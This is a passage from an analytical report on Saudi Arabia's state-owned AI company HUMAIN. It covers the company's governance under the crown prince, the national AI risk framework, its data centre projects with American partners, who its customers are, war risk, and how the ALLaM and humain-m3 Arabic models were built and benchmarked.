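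HUMAIN could end up processing much of the state's data about its residents, which would make the ruler's chairmanship a greater concern. The Ministry of Commerce already uses one of HUMAIN's Nvidia clusters, according to DGA Group, and a draft policy would make AI the default consideration for public services. However, SDAIA's guideline forbids government bodies from putting restricted data into generative AI tools and asks for human review of everything the tools produce.

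Foreign customers can't yet use the data embassies that Amin offers as an answer to their worries about Saudi courts and ministries. Saudi Arabia released a draft law to create them for consultation in April 2025 but has not enacted it, according to CMS. Until it does, foreign customers have to rely on their contracts, encryption and existing Saudi law.

### Safety rules for the models

Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law, so any commitment HUMAIN makes about testing its models or publishing the results is largely voluntary. The closest thing to a national standard is a risk management framework that SDAIA published in 2026. It applies to government and private organisations and specifically covers large language models, but it contains no rules for testing them. Each organisation identifies and scores its own risks and decides what to do about them.

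Gowling WLG explains that an organisation rates the likelihood of a harm in four steps, from "rare" (below 1% a year) to "near-certain" (50% or more), and its impact in four steps, from "low" to "catastrophic". It multiplies the two to get a score from 1 to 16. A near-certain but minor nuisance (4 × 1) gets the same medium score of 4 as a failure that would threaten public safety but has a 0.9% chance of happening each year (1 × 4).

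That is a poor way to rank the dangers of advanced AI that worry people most, because they are mostly unlikely but extremely harmful. Few organisations would treat those two risks alike, and the framework lets them shut down a system whatever its score. The weakness also matters less while HUMAIN mainly runs or adapts models that others have trained. It would matter much more if HUMAIN trained a frontier model, because the company would score the risk itself, under a regulator whose president sits on HUMAIN's board.

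### Founders have power too

Defenders of HUMAIN can point out that private AI companies also concentrate power. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through shares with extra votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him. Private ownership therefore doesn't prevent one person from deciding how a powerful AI system behaves.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a private board would automatically restrain its chairman, but it is much weaker on checks from outside the company. Zuckerberg doesn't appoint the officials who regulate Meta, and he can't have a critic arrested. Journalists, courts and rival companies can challenge him.

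A private lab can also refuse its government, as Anthropic did in its clash with the Pentagon. If a Saudi ministry wanted HUMAIN's help with mass surveillance, the chief executive could object, but his chairman is the prime minister. This seems to be the most important difference between private and state ownership. It applies to any state-owned developer to some extent, though in some countries independent courts or an elected parliament might still block the request.

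A private company can also become too powerful for its government to control, which is one reason some forecasters expect states to step in. That risk justifies giving a state some authority over AI companies, but not having the same person chair the company, its owner and its regulators.

### Speed

The ruler's backing helps HUMAIN get land, electricity and permits quickly, and a board full of ministers can settle in one meeting what might otherwise take months of letters. Critics can accept this and still argue that the arrangement is dangerous for the same reason it is fast, which is that the ruler doesn't need anyone else to agree.

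The Crown Prince may well have been right about the 2020 share purchases, and his board too cautious, since markets recovered strongly later that year. The fund can also reverse a quick decision to buy shares, at a cost it can measure. A second opinion is worth more before releasing a dangerous model or handing over the conversations of a million users, because those decisions would be much harder to undo.

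HUMAIN could keep most of its speed without the crown prince as chairman. If he chaired only the body that allocates land and electricity, he could still remove obstacles, as Fahd did for SABIC. HUMAIN would lose some prestige abroad, and its chief executive would lose his direct access to the crown prince. But its directors could reject a bad project without overruling the country's ruler.

### What a listing would disclose

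HUMAIN is preparing to sell shares, and its defenders can argue that this will bring the scrutiny it lacks. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, so investors could see how much of HUMAIN's revenue comes from ministries and other PIF companies, what it pays its directors and, probably, what Aramco received with its 49% stake. That would be an improvement, particularly for judging whether the state is covering HUMAIN's losses.

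Outsiders would learn little about the other complaints from audited accounts. An auditor checks whether revenue is real, but doesn't normally report how often a security agency asked for user data or whether the company tested a model before releasing it. Private shareholders with small stakes would have no power to demand that information either.

Disclosure also depends on people being free to criticize what is disclosed. The King appoints the chairman of the Capital Market Authority, which regulates Saudi share sales, and he named a new one in August 2026, Arab News reported. Al-Zamil was arrested after he questioned the figures for an earlier state share sale. Whatever the reason for the arrest, a Saudi analyst who thought HUMAIN's forecasts were too optimistic would have cause to be careful about saying so publicly. A listing in New York or London would help more than a Saudi one, because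 a foreign regulator could demand answers and foreign analysts could write what they liked.

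## What was signed with American firms and what has been built

The Crown Prince's backing is supposed to benefit HUMAIN mainly by helping it move fast, and the company's building record is the best test of that. HUMAIN has signed agreements quickly, and since May 2025 it and its American partners have announced projects totaling roughly 2 GW. But probably only some tens of megawatts are running in late 2026, and the first 100 MW building with a published opening date is due in 2028.

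Companies use the word "deal" for very different things, so this section sorts the projects into five stages. A project is announced when the companies have published a plan or signed a preliminary agreement. It is contracted when a builder or customer has signed a binding contract, and licensed when the US government has cleared the chips. It is under construction when building has started, and running when the machines are serving customers. Projects don't always follow this order, because a builder can start work before the chips are licensed.

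### Nvidia

Nvidia announced its partnership with HUMAIN on 13 May 2025. HUMAIN would invest in data centres of up to 500 MW over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips, starting with 18,000 GB300s. On 19 November, the day of the American chip approval, HUMAIN raised the plan to as many as 600,000 chips within three years (HUMAIN, 2025). Some of the chips would go to the United States, where HUMAIN and the American company Global AI want to build a campus. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned HUMAIN three times on a call with investors that day (Kahn, 2025).

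The most specific Nvidia plan dates from October 2026 and is much smaller. It covers up to 84 MW and about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). HUMAIN planned to start installing the first 14 MW, about 6,000 Blackwell chips, in the last quarter of 2026. The other 70 MW would use about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips. The unnamed American customer is due to get 50 MW of this in June 2027, and HUMAIN's own cloud service is due to get the other 20 MW a month or two later. Both Vera Rubin projects still needed final agreements in October.

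These 27,000 chips are 4.5% of the 600,000, and the last of them are due more than halfway through the three years. HUMAIN hasn't said whether they count towards the 600,000.

The new figures allow about 3.3 kW per chip in the Vera Rubin phase, more than the rule of thumb of 2 kW, which would have given 42,000 chips for 84 MW. At the higher rate, 3 GW would power about 900,000 chips instead of 1.5 million. 27,000 chips would be fewer than the 35,000 that Washington approved in November 2025. But that limit is on computing power, and a Vera Rubin chip has much more of it than a GB300, so HUMAIN or its customer may need another licence.

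### AMD and Cisco

In May 2025, AMD and HUMAIN planned to deploy 500 MW over five years. In November they added Cisco and raised the target to as much as 1 GW by 2030, through a joint venture with all three companies as investors (AMD, 2025). HUMAIN would provide the data centres, AMD the chips and Cisco the network equipment. The venture was to begin operating in 2026, with a first phase of 100 MW built around AMD's MI450 chips. Luma AI, an American startup that makes video-generating models, had already contracted to buy the whole 100 MW, according to Datamation's *AMD, Cisco, and HUMAIN Launch AI Joint Venture* (2025).

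At the end of August 2026, AMD (2026) reported that its systems were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". This is the best evidence that HUMAIN can operate advanced American chips. It comes from the supplier, which would have to answer to its shareholders for a false claim.

The running systems are separate from the project the three companies had promised. They use the MI355X, an earlier chip than the MI450, and AMD neither gave their size nor described them as part of the joint venture. The venture's next step is up to 250 MW, with the first capacity expected in the second half of 2027. This phase seems to include the original 100 MW, which would then be about a year late. AMD says the venture is still on track for 1 GW by 2030, which would require adding another 750 MW in roughly three years after the first machines start up.

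### The 500 MW site with xAI

Elon Musk announced the largest project on 19 November 2025, alongside Huang at an investment forum in Washington. His company xAI, which makes the Grok models, would develop a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN, using Nvidia chips, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). HUMAIN called the data centre xAI's first large deployment outside the United States and said it would train future Grok models and answer users' queries. The companies planned to start with 50 MW, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Announces xAI, Humain, Nvidia Partnership To Launch 500MW Project* (2025).

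In its own release, HUMAIN named xAI as its partner for the cluster of about 18,000 GB300s it had announced "earlier this year". These are the same 18,000 chips as in Nvidia's May announcement, so adding the two announcements together would count them twice. The chips would draw between 36 and 50 MW, which fits the planned first stage, and would make up about half of those Washington has approved.

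Neither company appears to have reported that construction has started. xAI, in which HUMAIN also bought shares, has become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes the social network X, had revenue of only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, the first 18,000 chips alone would cost about $720 million. SpaceX could probably raise the money for a 500 MW site, but the project would have to compete for funding with xAI's American data centres.

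### Amazon, Qualcomm and Groq

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and HUMAIN announced an "AI Zone" in Riyadh in May 2025, as part of a joint plan to invest more than $5 billion. In November HUMAIN said that AWS would deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips there, which would make HUMAIN's role closer to a landlord's. At 2 kW per chip, 150,000 chips would need about 300 MW. That many chips would also be more than four times HUMAIN's known allotment, so AWS would presumably need its own licence. There is no public sign that the zone has opened.

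If AWS took its 150,000 chips and xAI filled 500 MW with the same number of chips per megawatt, the two would use 400,000 of the 600,000 Nvidia chips in HUMAIN's November 2025 plan. Much of that plan would then depend on decisions by Amazon and SpaceX.

Qualcomm, best known for mobile phone chips, wants to sell chips for data centres. It signed a preliminary agreement with HUMAIN in May 2025 and that October named HUMAIN the first customer for its new AI200 and AI250 systems, which are designed for inference. HUMAIN aimed to deploy 200 MW of them, starting in 2026. Qualcomm had more to gain from the announcement than most suppliers because it needed a first customer to show to other potential buyers. No deliveries have been publicly reported.

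Groq has run machines in the kingdom longer than any other partner. The American company makes chips for inference and rents them out through its own cloud service. In December 2024 it opened a data centre in Dammam with Aramco Digital, which Amin was then running. Semafor reported in August 2025 that HUMAIN and Groq were hosting what they called the world's largest inference hub, with users in more than 130 countries. The Dammam centre is a success and Groq installed it quickly, but it opened before HUMAIN existed. Groq's future has become less clear since Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder at the end of 2025.

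### The building sites

American companies supply the chips, but most of the builders are Saudi or from elsewhere in the region. HUMAIN is mostly the client or joint developer, so the speed of construction depends heavily on its contractors.

Work is furthest along at the Oxagon site that HUMAIN shares with DataVolt. MEED reports that the first 100 MW should be available in 2028. When Neom and DataVolt signed their first agreement in February 2025, three months before HUMAIN's launch, they expected 1.5 GW to be operating by 2028. The current phase is 360 MW, and 1.5 GW is now planned for the whole campus. DataVolt hopes to sharply cut the development time of its $1 billion data centre at Neom (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*).

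HUMAIN is building in Riyadh through its joint venture with stc, whose data centre subsidiary is center3. According to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026), an Egyptian and an Indian contractor jointly won the venture's first known building contract, worth about $200 million, in October 2026. The first phase is only 16.2 MW and should take 16 months, so it would open in early 2028. A second phase would bring the site to 50 MW.

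HUMAIN's tender for the 100 MW Al-Saad site in Riyadh includes an option to double the capacity, MEED reported in mid-October. A larger contract, awarded to the Saudi technology company Al Moammar Information Systems, has grown from 50 MW to 250 MW and is worth about $2.3 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The data centre developer AirTrunk has signed up for a first campus worth $3 billion, enough to pay for about 260 MW of buildings at ordinary prices.

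HUMAIN has awarded a contract for a 6 GW campus, which is twice its capacity target for 2030. Judging by the title of MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026), the contract covers the campus infrastructure but not the data centres. HUMAIN awarded it on the basis of "early contractor involvement", which usually means that the builder joins before the design is finished and helps to plan and price the work. HUMAIN could still build only a small part of the campus and leave the rest of the land empty.

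HUMAIN's large sites seem to cost somewhat less to build than the industry average, and its small one slightly more, although the contracts may not cover the same work. The Al Moammar contract comes to about $9.4 million per megawatt, the Al-Saad contract to an estimated $10 million, and the contract for the small site with center3 to $12.3 million. Amin put the industry average at $11–12 million.

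### Every project by stage

The table gives the furthest stage that public evidence supports in early December 2026.

| Stage | Project | Size | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running** | Groq inference hub | Not published | Open since December 2024 |
| **Running** | AMD MI355X systems | Not published | Live by August 2026 |
| **Under construction** | Oxagon, first part | 100 MW | 2028 |
| **Licensed (probably)** | Nvidia Blackwell phase | 14 MW | From late 2026 |
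| **Contracted** | Al Moammar data centres | 250 MW | Not published |
| **Contracted** | Riyadh site with center3, first phase | 16.2 MW | Early 2028 |
| **Contracted** | Infrastructure for the 6 GW campus | No data centres yet | Not published |
| **Announced** | Al-Saad site, Riyadh (out to tender) | 100 MW | Not published |
| **Announced** | AMD and Cisco venture, next phase | Up to 250 MW | From the second half of 2027 |
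| **Announced** | Nvidia Vera Rubin phase | 70 MW | June to August 2027 |
| **Announced** | xAI site | 500 MW | Not published |
| **Announced** | AWS AI Zone | Up to 150,000 chips | Not published |
| **Announced** | Qualcomm systems | 200 MW | From 2026 |
| **Announced** | AirTrunk campus | $3 billion | Not published |
| **Announced** | American campus with Global AI | Not published | Not published |

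The Nvidia Blackwell phase's place in the licensed row is inferred. Its 6,000 chips fit well within the November 2025 approval, and HUMAIN is unlikely to have planned to install them within weeks without permission to receive them. The Al Moammar sites may belong one stage higher, because work on the original 50 MW could have begun.

Adding up the whole table could count the same capacity twice, because some rows describe chips and others describe the buildings that house chips. AMD's 250 MW, for example, might go into the halls that Al Moammar is building. The buildings under construction or contracted total about 366 MW, which is 12% of the 3 GW target. They would add almost 80% to the 467 MW that all of Saudi Arabia's data centres had in early 2026.

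### How much is running

HUMAIN doesn't publish its running capacity, and no estimate from satellite images seems to be public for its sites. Such an estimate would help, because the cooling equipment outside a data centre shows roughly how much heat it can remove, and so how much power it can use. Without one, any figure has to come from indirect evidence.

The 35,000 GB300 chips that Washington approved would draw about 70 or 80 MW. That is roughly the most HUMAIN could be running unless it has an unpublished licence, relies on chips licensed to its customers, or uses a lot of hardware that export controls don't cover.

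National figures suggest that HUMAIN added little capacity before the spring of 2026. Saudi Arabia had more than 60 data centres with around 440 MW in 2025 (Diaaeddine, 2026, *Saudi Arabia's data center race*), and the official total for the first quarter of 2026 was 467 MW. All operators together therefore added about 27 MW, so no 100 MW site can have opened in that time. AMD's systems have since started up, and the first of Nvidia's 14 MW may have followed.

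HUMAIN is running perhaps 20 to 80 MW in early December 2026, probably in the lower half of that range. The lower figure is less certain than the upper one because it assumes that a commercial AMD installation and the Groq hub together come to at least 20 MW. This estimate would be 1% to 3% of HUMAIN's 2030 target and 4% to 17% of the kingdom's early 2026 total.

### Is that fast?

In August 2025 Amin told Semafor that he had secured the electricity for a 100 MW data centre that HUMAIN would deliver in 2026. The company doesn't appear to have announced the centre's opening. Together with the delay to the AMD venture and the smaller first phase at Oxagon, this suggests that HUMAIN's 2026 dates were too optimistic by a year or more.

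HUMAIN was founded in May 2025 and spent its first six months waiting for an American licence, so it could hardly have finished several large data centres by now. Data centres of that size commonly take about two years to build. Sixteen months for a small site in Riyadh and a 2028 date for 100 MW at Oxagon are quite normal for the industry.

Private companies have moved faster than HUMAIN, though its supporters claim that state backing makes it exceptionally fast. In 2024 xAI got its first large cluster running in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. The comparison is a little unfair, because xAI used an existing factory and temporary gas turbines and didn't need an export licence, but it does show that one determined owner can move very quickly without state backing.

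State backing has helped HUMAIN most with land and power, which don't seem to have caused its delays. The state is still preparing power capacity well ahead of the chips that would use it. Of the two loans that HUMAIN signed with the infrastructure fund Infra in November 2026, one pays for substations and power lines for up to 1 GW and the other for chips that need about 25 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies. The grid connections should be useful later, but only with enough chips to use the power.

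Power might become a constraint once the big sites open. *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) reports that the country may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030 to supply its data centres, as well as high-voltage substations and large batteries. Amin, however, has said he isn't worried about the grid.

HUMAIN would also have to build much faster to meet its 2030 target. Saudi Arabia's data centre capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in early 2026, or roughly 90 MW a year for the whole country. To reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, HUMAIN alone would have to add over 700 MW a year for four years. Even the lower target of 1.9 GW would take more than 450 MW a year. The average Saudi data centre is smaller than 8 MW, so local builders and grid engineers have little experience with 100 MW sites.

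### Who has bought the capacity

Amin says that HUMAIN sells all its capacity before deploying it. In August 2025, he similarly told Semafor that the company had sold out its existing data centres and those under construction. That claim was hard to assess because HUMAIN had not disclosed how much capacity it had, and a small data centre is easy to sell out.

Several customers are now known by name or nationality, though some of their commitments are weak:

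| Customer | Capacity | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW | Announced, with no known start |
| Luma AI | 100 MW | Contracted in November 2025 |
| Cohere | At least 50 MW | Agreed |
| Unnamed American company | 50 MW | Final agreement outstanding in October 2026 |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary agreement |
| HUMAIN's own cloud service | 20 MW | Final agreement outstanding in October 2026 |

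Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, would take up to half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Nebius rents computing capacity to other companies, so it would have to find customers for its share.

HUMAIN and DataVolt announced the start of construction at Oxagon at the beginning of September 2026, before they had announced any customer for it. The Nebius agreement followed in October, and half of the 100 MW still has no customer. Amin's claim can still be right if "deploying" means installing the chips, which is more than a year away. But the risk in a data centre begins when the owner starts paying for the building, and by that point HUMAIN had not sold everything.

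Preliminary agreements can be valuable to HUMAIN even if the customer later withdraws. Infra's lending rules require borrowers to have at least half of a project's capacity contracted "or in advanced negotiation". Nebius's share of the first stage at Oxagon is exactly half. It isn't known whether Infra will lend to that project, but such a rule gives any developer a reason to announce customers early.

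HUMAIN has also invested in some of its customers. It holds shares in xAI, and it led a $900 million investment in Luma that Luma announced the same week as the 100 MW contract. Luma can use that money to pay for computing in Saudi Arabia. The arrangement isn't improper, and American chipmakers and cloud companies have made similar ones. But Luma's contract is weaker evidence of demand than one from a company HUMAIN hadn't funded. The unnamed American customer's contract would be better evidence if HUMAIN hasn't funded that company.

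Foreign companies account for more than 90% of the planned capacity in the table, even excluding xAI. Nobody has published a breakdown of the machines now running. In August 2025 only about 1% of HUMAIN's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor. The Saudi share of the computing could be far higher, because a student abroad who tries out Groq's service would count as much as a Saudi ministry that uses it all day.

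How much the Saudi state uses is unknown. The Ministry of Commerce has a cluster, and other public bodies may buy through HUMAIN's cloud service. In August 2026, HUMAIN and AMD launched a smaller ready-made system for Saudi companies that are just starting with AI, aimed at industries such as oil and gas, finance and manufacturing (Arab News, *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access*, 2026).

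HUMAIN's own use of its machines is equally unclear. Nexithon Technologies points out that HUMAIN can fill empty machines by training and running its own models, and that it hasn't disclosed what it charges itself. A data centre could therefore look full while earning very little. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson warned in 2025 that Saudi Arabia could repeat China's data centre boom, which left nearly 80% of computing power unused, unless it attracted the people and software to use the machines. HUMAIN's focus on foreign customers reduces its need for local software developers, but it could lose those customers if they find somewhere cheaper or safer.

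### The war

The attacks on Gulf AI infrastructure during the war between the United States and Iran made safety a practical concern for those customers. There appear to be no public reports of damage to a HUMAIN data centre. In September 2026, HUMAIN said construction was still on schedule despite the war, Hancock reported.

HUMAIN was preparing to sell shares and could hardly have said anything else, so its partners' behaviour is better evidence. Between the end of August and the end of October, when the risk was clear to everyone, AMD confirmed its 250 MW phase, DataVolt broke ground at Oxagon, two foreign contractors took on the site in Riyadh, and Nebius and the unnamed American customer made their plans. The war clearly hasn't deterred everyone, but Nebius and the American customer had made only preliminary commitments and can wait before they sign. The silence about the xAI and AWS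 projects may be related to the war, but nothing public shows that it is, and both projects would also need many more licensed chips.

Oxagon has an advantage over some other sites because it is on the Red Sea, on the opposite side of the country from Iran. But it relies on undersea cables to Europe and Africa, and breaks in Red Sea cables disrupted internet traffic in 2024 and 2025. A customer could tolerate a slow connection for a few days if it only trained models there, but not if it served users around the world.

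How widely HUMAIN spreads its data centres also affects how much it would lose in an attack. At the prices used earlier, a 100 MW data centre full of chips is worth about $3 billion. If HUMAIN builds such sites around the country, one strike would destroy at most one of them. A 6 GW campus would put sixty times as much capacity in one place, and damage to a shared substation could stop a large part of it. The campus would be cheaper to supply with power and probably easier to defend, so it isn't obvious which is better.

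A state owner may be able to bear war risk more easily than a private one. If insurers refused to cover missile damage, a private developer's lenders would probably insist that it stop building. The Saudi state could cover any losses itself and continue construction. But it can't make Nebius or an American AI company accept the risk, and they could rent the same chips in Texas or Finland.

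## Which models HUMAIN makes and which it takes from others

xAI, Luma and Cohere all want HUMAIN's machines for models of their own. A sceptic would say that this is HUMAIN's real business. On this view it runs data centres, resells access to other companies' models and buys shares in AI firms, and it counts as a model developer only because it inherited ALLaM from a government agency.

Much of the evidence comes from Amin himself. In September 2026 he described two lines of business to Martin, building sites for the largest cloud companies and selling access to frontier models through a marketplace. He also said that nobody in the Middle East could yet claim to have built a "state-of-the-art frontier model". Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025) reported that HUMAIN aims to rank third in AI infrastructure. That is a goal for buildings and machines, and a country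 could reach it without training any models.

ALLaM and humain-m3 are HUMAIN's two candidates for a strong model that its own staff trained and can improve without outside help. The sceptics would be wrong if either model met that description.

### How ALLaM was built

*ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes four models that the Saudi data authority's National Center for AI trained before HUMAIN existed. Three started as the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. The team trained the fourth, which also has 7 billion parameters, from scratch, starting with random parameter values.

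Starting from Llama 2 is called continued training, in which the developer trains a finished model further on new text, in this case a mixture of Arabic and English. This avoids most of the cost of training from scratch, because the finished model already contains much general knowledge. The main danger is "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model loses its ability in English as it is trained on Arabic.

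The team had 4 trillion tokens of reasonably good English text (a token is a word or a piece of one) but was short of Arabic. It collected Arabic web pages, news, books, Wikipedia articles and transcripts of recordings, then removed duplicates, spam and anything shorter than 30 words. That left 270 billion tokens. The team doubled this by translating English books, web pages, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers with its own software.

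Half of ALLaM's Arabic training data was therefore translated from English. The translations were a sensible technical choice because they made training more stable and reduced forgetting. They were less suited to the aim of building a model rooted in Arab culture, since a translated encyclopedia still covers the subjects that English speakers chose to write about.

Short trial runs with six ratios of Arabic to English suggested that 45% Arabic and 55% English worked best. The full mixture came to 1.2 trillion tokens. The two smaller Llama-based models trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion.

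### Teaching the model to read Arabic

A language model reads text as tokens, which a program called a tokenizer picks from a fixed list. Llama 2's list was made mostly for English, so its tokenizer often split Arabic words into single letters or even smaller units. If it splits *maktaba* (library), which has five letters in Arabic script, into five tokens, the model needs five steps to write one word. Splitting words this way also makes an Arabic document take up far more of the limited text the model can consider at once.

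The centre's engineers trained a separate Arabic tokenizer and added the tokens that Llama 2's list lacked, so that a common word could become one token. A model represents each token as a long row of numbers that it learns in training, and Llama 2 had no such numbers for the new tokens. The engineers gave each new token the average of the numbers for its old pieces, so *maktaba* would start with the average of the numbers for its five letters. The model learned much faster this way than when the new tokens started with random numbers.

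The model built from scratch was trained on all 4 trillion English tokens first and the Arabic-English mixture second. Small experiments had suggested that starting with both languages at once could slow the learning of both or weaken the English. The finished model did better on exam questions in both languages than the Llama-based one of the same size. This may be due to the amount of training data rather than to training from scratch, since the finished model was trained on 5.2 trillion tokens in all and the Llama-based one on about 3.2 trillion, counting Meta's original training.

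A Saudi state body has carried out every stage of building a language model, on a small scale. Bari and colleagues had between 128 and 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips at different times and put their total use at about 5 million chip-hours. Amin told Martin that ALLaM took about 4,000 chips, compared with the hundreds of thousands that OpenAI has. His figure is well above the paper's maximum, but he may have been thinking of the later 34-billion-parameter version, which the paper doesn't cover.

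If an A100 cost $2 an hour to rent, 5 million hours would cost $10 million. HUMAIN invested 300 times as much, $3 billion, in xAI. This comparison leaves out salaries and data, so it is only a rough guide to how the money has been spent.

### ALLaM against its rivals

HUMAIN's *POWERING THE NEXT GENERATION OF AI* describes ALLaM 34B as "Built in Saudi Arabia by Saudis", with more than 500 billion Arabic tokens, close to the size of the 2024 collection. It isn't clear whether this version was trained from scratch or built on another developer's model. HUMAIN also says that an independent benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) ranks it first among Arabic models built in the Arab world, which excludes all American and Chinese models.

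The omission matters, judging by the scores that HUMAIN's *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview* reports for the smaller model trained from scratch. The table gives averages across a dozen Arabic measures and a similar number of English ones. Qwen is a family of general models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Parameters | Arabic average | English average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 7 billion | 64.4 | 46.9 |
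| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 71.3 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 71.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 76.9 | 70.1 |

ALLaM scored about four points higher than the Chinese model of the same size in Arabic and about eight points lower in English. The Chinese model with twice as many parameters scored seven points higher than ALLaM in Arabic. ALLaM's developers ran these tests and compiled several of them, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased against ALLaM.

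These models are all old now, but the result still matters for small national developers. If a larger general model is better at Arabic than a specialised one, it may make more sense for them to download the larger model and add Arabic to it. HUMAIN eventually bought a model made this way.

### The test of HUMAIN Chat

*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, a paper from August 2025, tested the model through HUMAIN Chat. Its 23 prompts covered formal Arabic, five regional dialects, mixed Arabic and English, facts, arithmetic, reasoning about time, creative writing, and attempts to get harmful answers. Each prompt was run five times, and the AI models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each marked all 115 answers out of 5.

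ALLaM scored highest on writing and mixed-language prompts, averaging 4.92 on each. It averaged 4.74 for formal Arabic, 4.64 for reasoning and 4.54 for safety. It scored lowest on dialect, at 4.21, which matters for a chat app because people mostly speak and text in dialect.

The paper concluded that ALLaM was ready for practical use, but 23 prompts, or about two per subject if spread evenly, are too few to support that. Running each prompt five times shows how consistent the app is, but little about how it would handle a different question. The AI judges may also miss unnatural wording in Gulf or Moroccan Arabic that a native speaker would notice immediately. The scores cover only ALLaM, so we can't tell whether 4.92 is exceptional or typical of good chatbots in 2025.

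Testing through the app measures what users get, but it does not let outsiders separate the model's behaviour from any filters or hidden instructions that HUMAIN has added.

### Who made humain-m3

HUMAIN announced its strongest Arabic model, humain-m3, on 3 September 2026 at LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh. The model has 428 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many as ALLaM 34B. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides much of the model into many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It uses about 23 billion parameters, or 5%, for each token. This lets it hold as much knowledge as a very large model while needing far less computation per token, though the operator still has to keep all the parameters in memory.

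The model is built on MiniMax-M3, which the Shanghai company MiniMax released as an open-weight model in June. It was then trained further on more than a trillion tokens of text originally written in Arabic. That is nearly four times as many as the ALLaM team had in 2024 before it added translations, although different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The Saudi centre had already used broadly the same method on Llama 2.

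Accounts differ on who did the extra training. In *大模型出海有新模式！沙特基于MiniMax底座，打造本土阿拉伯语大模型*, written for a Shanghai district government, 王 (2026) says that MiniMax supplied the base and HUMAIN's team adapted it. The state-run Global Times published a similar view. In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, Liu (2026) quotes an expert who says the Saudi partner gets infrastructure it can control and upgrade.

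HUMAIN (2026) described humain-m3 as "Developed by MiniMax" in the title of its press release, and said in the text, which GDN Online published, that it had commissioned the model and MiniMax had delivered it. HUMAIN's account is more believable than 王's, because a company that wants to be known for its models would be unlikely to give away credit for its own engineers' work. 王 also calls humain-m3 Saudi Arabia's first Arabic model, which overlooks ALLaM. HUMAIN's staff may still have chosen data or tested early versions, but MiniMax seems to have done most of the work.

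This is the best evidence for the sceptics. HUMAIN had inherited a team that knew how to add Arabic to an open model, but it hired a foreign lab when it wanted a much better Arabic model. It may have done so to save time, since the two releases were only three months apart.

Neither company appears to have said where the training happened. Amin says his deal with the US government keeps Chinese frontier labs from training on HUMAIN's machines, so MiniMax probably trained the model elsewhere.

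HUMAIN planned to publish the weights in October 2026, once safety training was complete. By early December no release seems to have been reported, and neither company appears to have explained the delay. Researchers and developers have had access to a preview since September, before safety training was finished. HUMAIN can withdraw a preview but not published weights, so offering the preview early is defensible, and the delay is a good sign if it is due to safety work.

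### What the 89.37% measures

HUMAIN says that humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic benchmarks and beat every frontier model it was compared with. *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives scores of 87.34% for Claude Opus 5 and 87.30% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The MiniMax base model scored about 80.3%, 9.03 points below humain-m3, so the Arabic training removed nearly half of its errors. humain-m3 came first on five of the seven tests.

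The seven appear to be the standard set that Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, in *HELM Arabic*, use for a public ranking run from Stanford University:

| Benchmark | What it contains |
|---|---|
| AlGhafa | Multiple-choice questions made from existing Arabic datasets |
| ArabicMMLU | School exam questions from North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf |
| Arabic EXAMS | High school exam questions in various subjects |
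| MadinahQA | Questions on Arabic language and grammar |
| AraTrust | Safety questions, including harmless requests with sensitive words |
| ALRAGE | Open questions about a given passage, which another model marks |
| ArbMMLU-HT | A widely used English knowledge test in human translation |

The lead over the American models is about two points. If each test had 1,000 questions, chance would typically shift the difference between two such averages by about half a point, so the lead is probably real on these tests. It is still small, given that the model was trained on a trillion extra tokens of Arabic and the American ones are general models not built specifically for Arabic.

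The list is mostly exam questions. A model could do very well on them and still write a clumsy business letter or fail to follow a conversation in Egyptian dialect. *ABBL*, which introduces a rival benchmark, says the existing Arabic tests cover few skills and neglect dialects and diacritics, the small marks that show vowels. It also says they risk contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. Old school exams are common on the Arabic web, and a trillion tokens of Arabic text could easily include some of them. None of the seven benchmarks is designed to test whether a model avoids criticizing the Saudi government.

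Some newer tests are closer to office work. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026) tests models on legal questions both with and without the text of the relevant statute. A humain-m3 score on that test would be more useful to a Saudi bank choosing a model than another school exam score, but no such score appears to be public.

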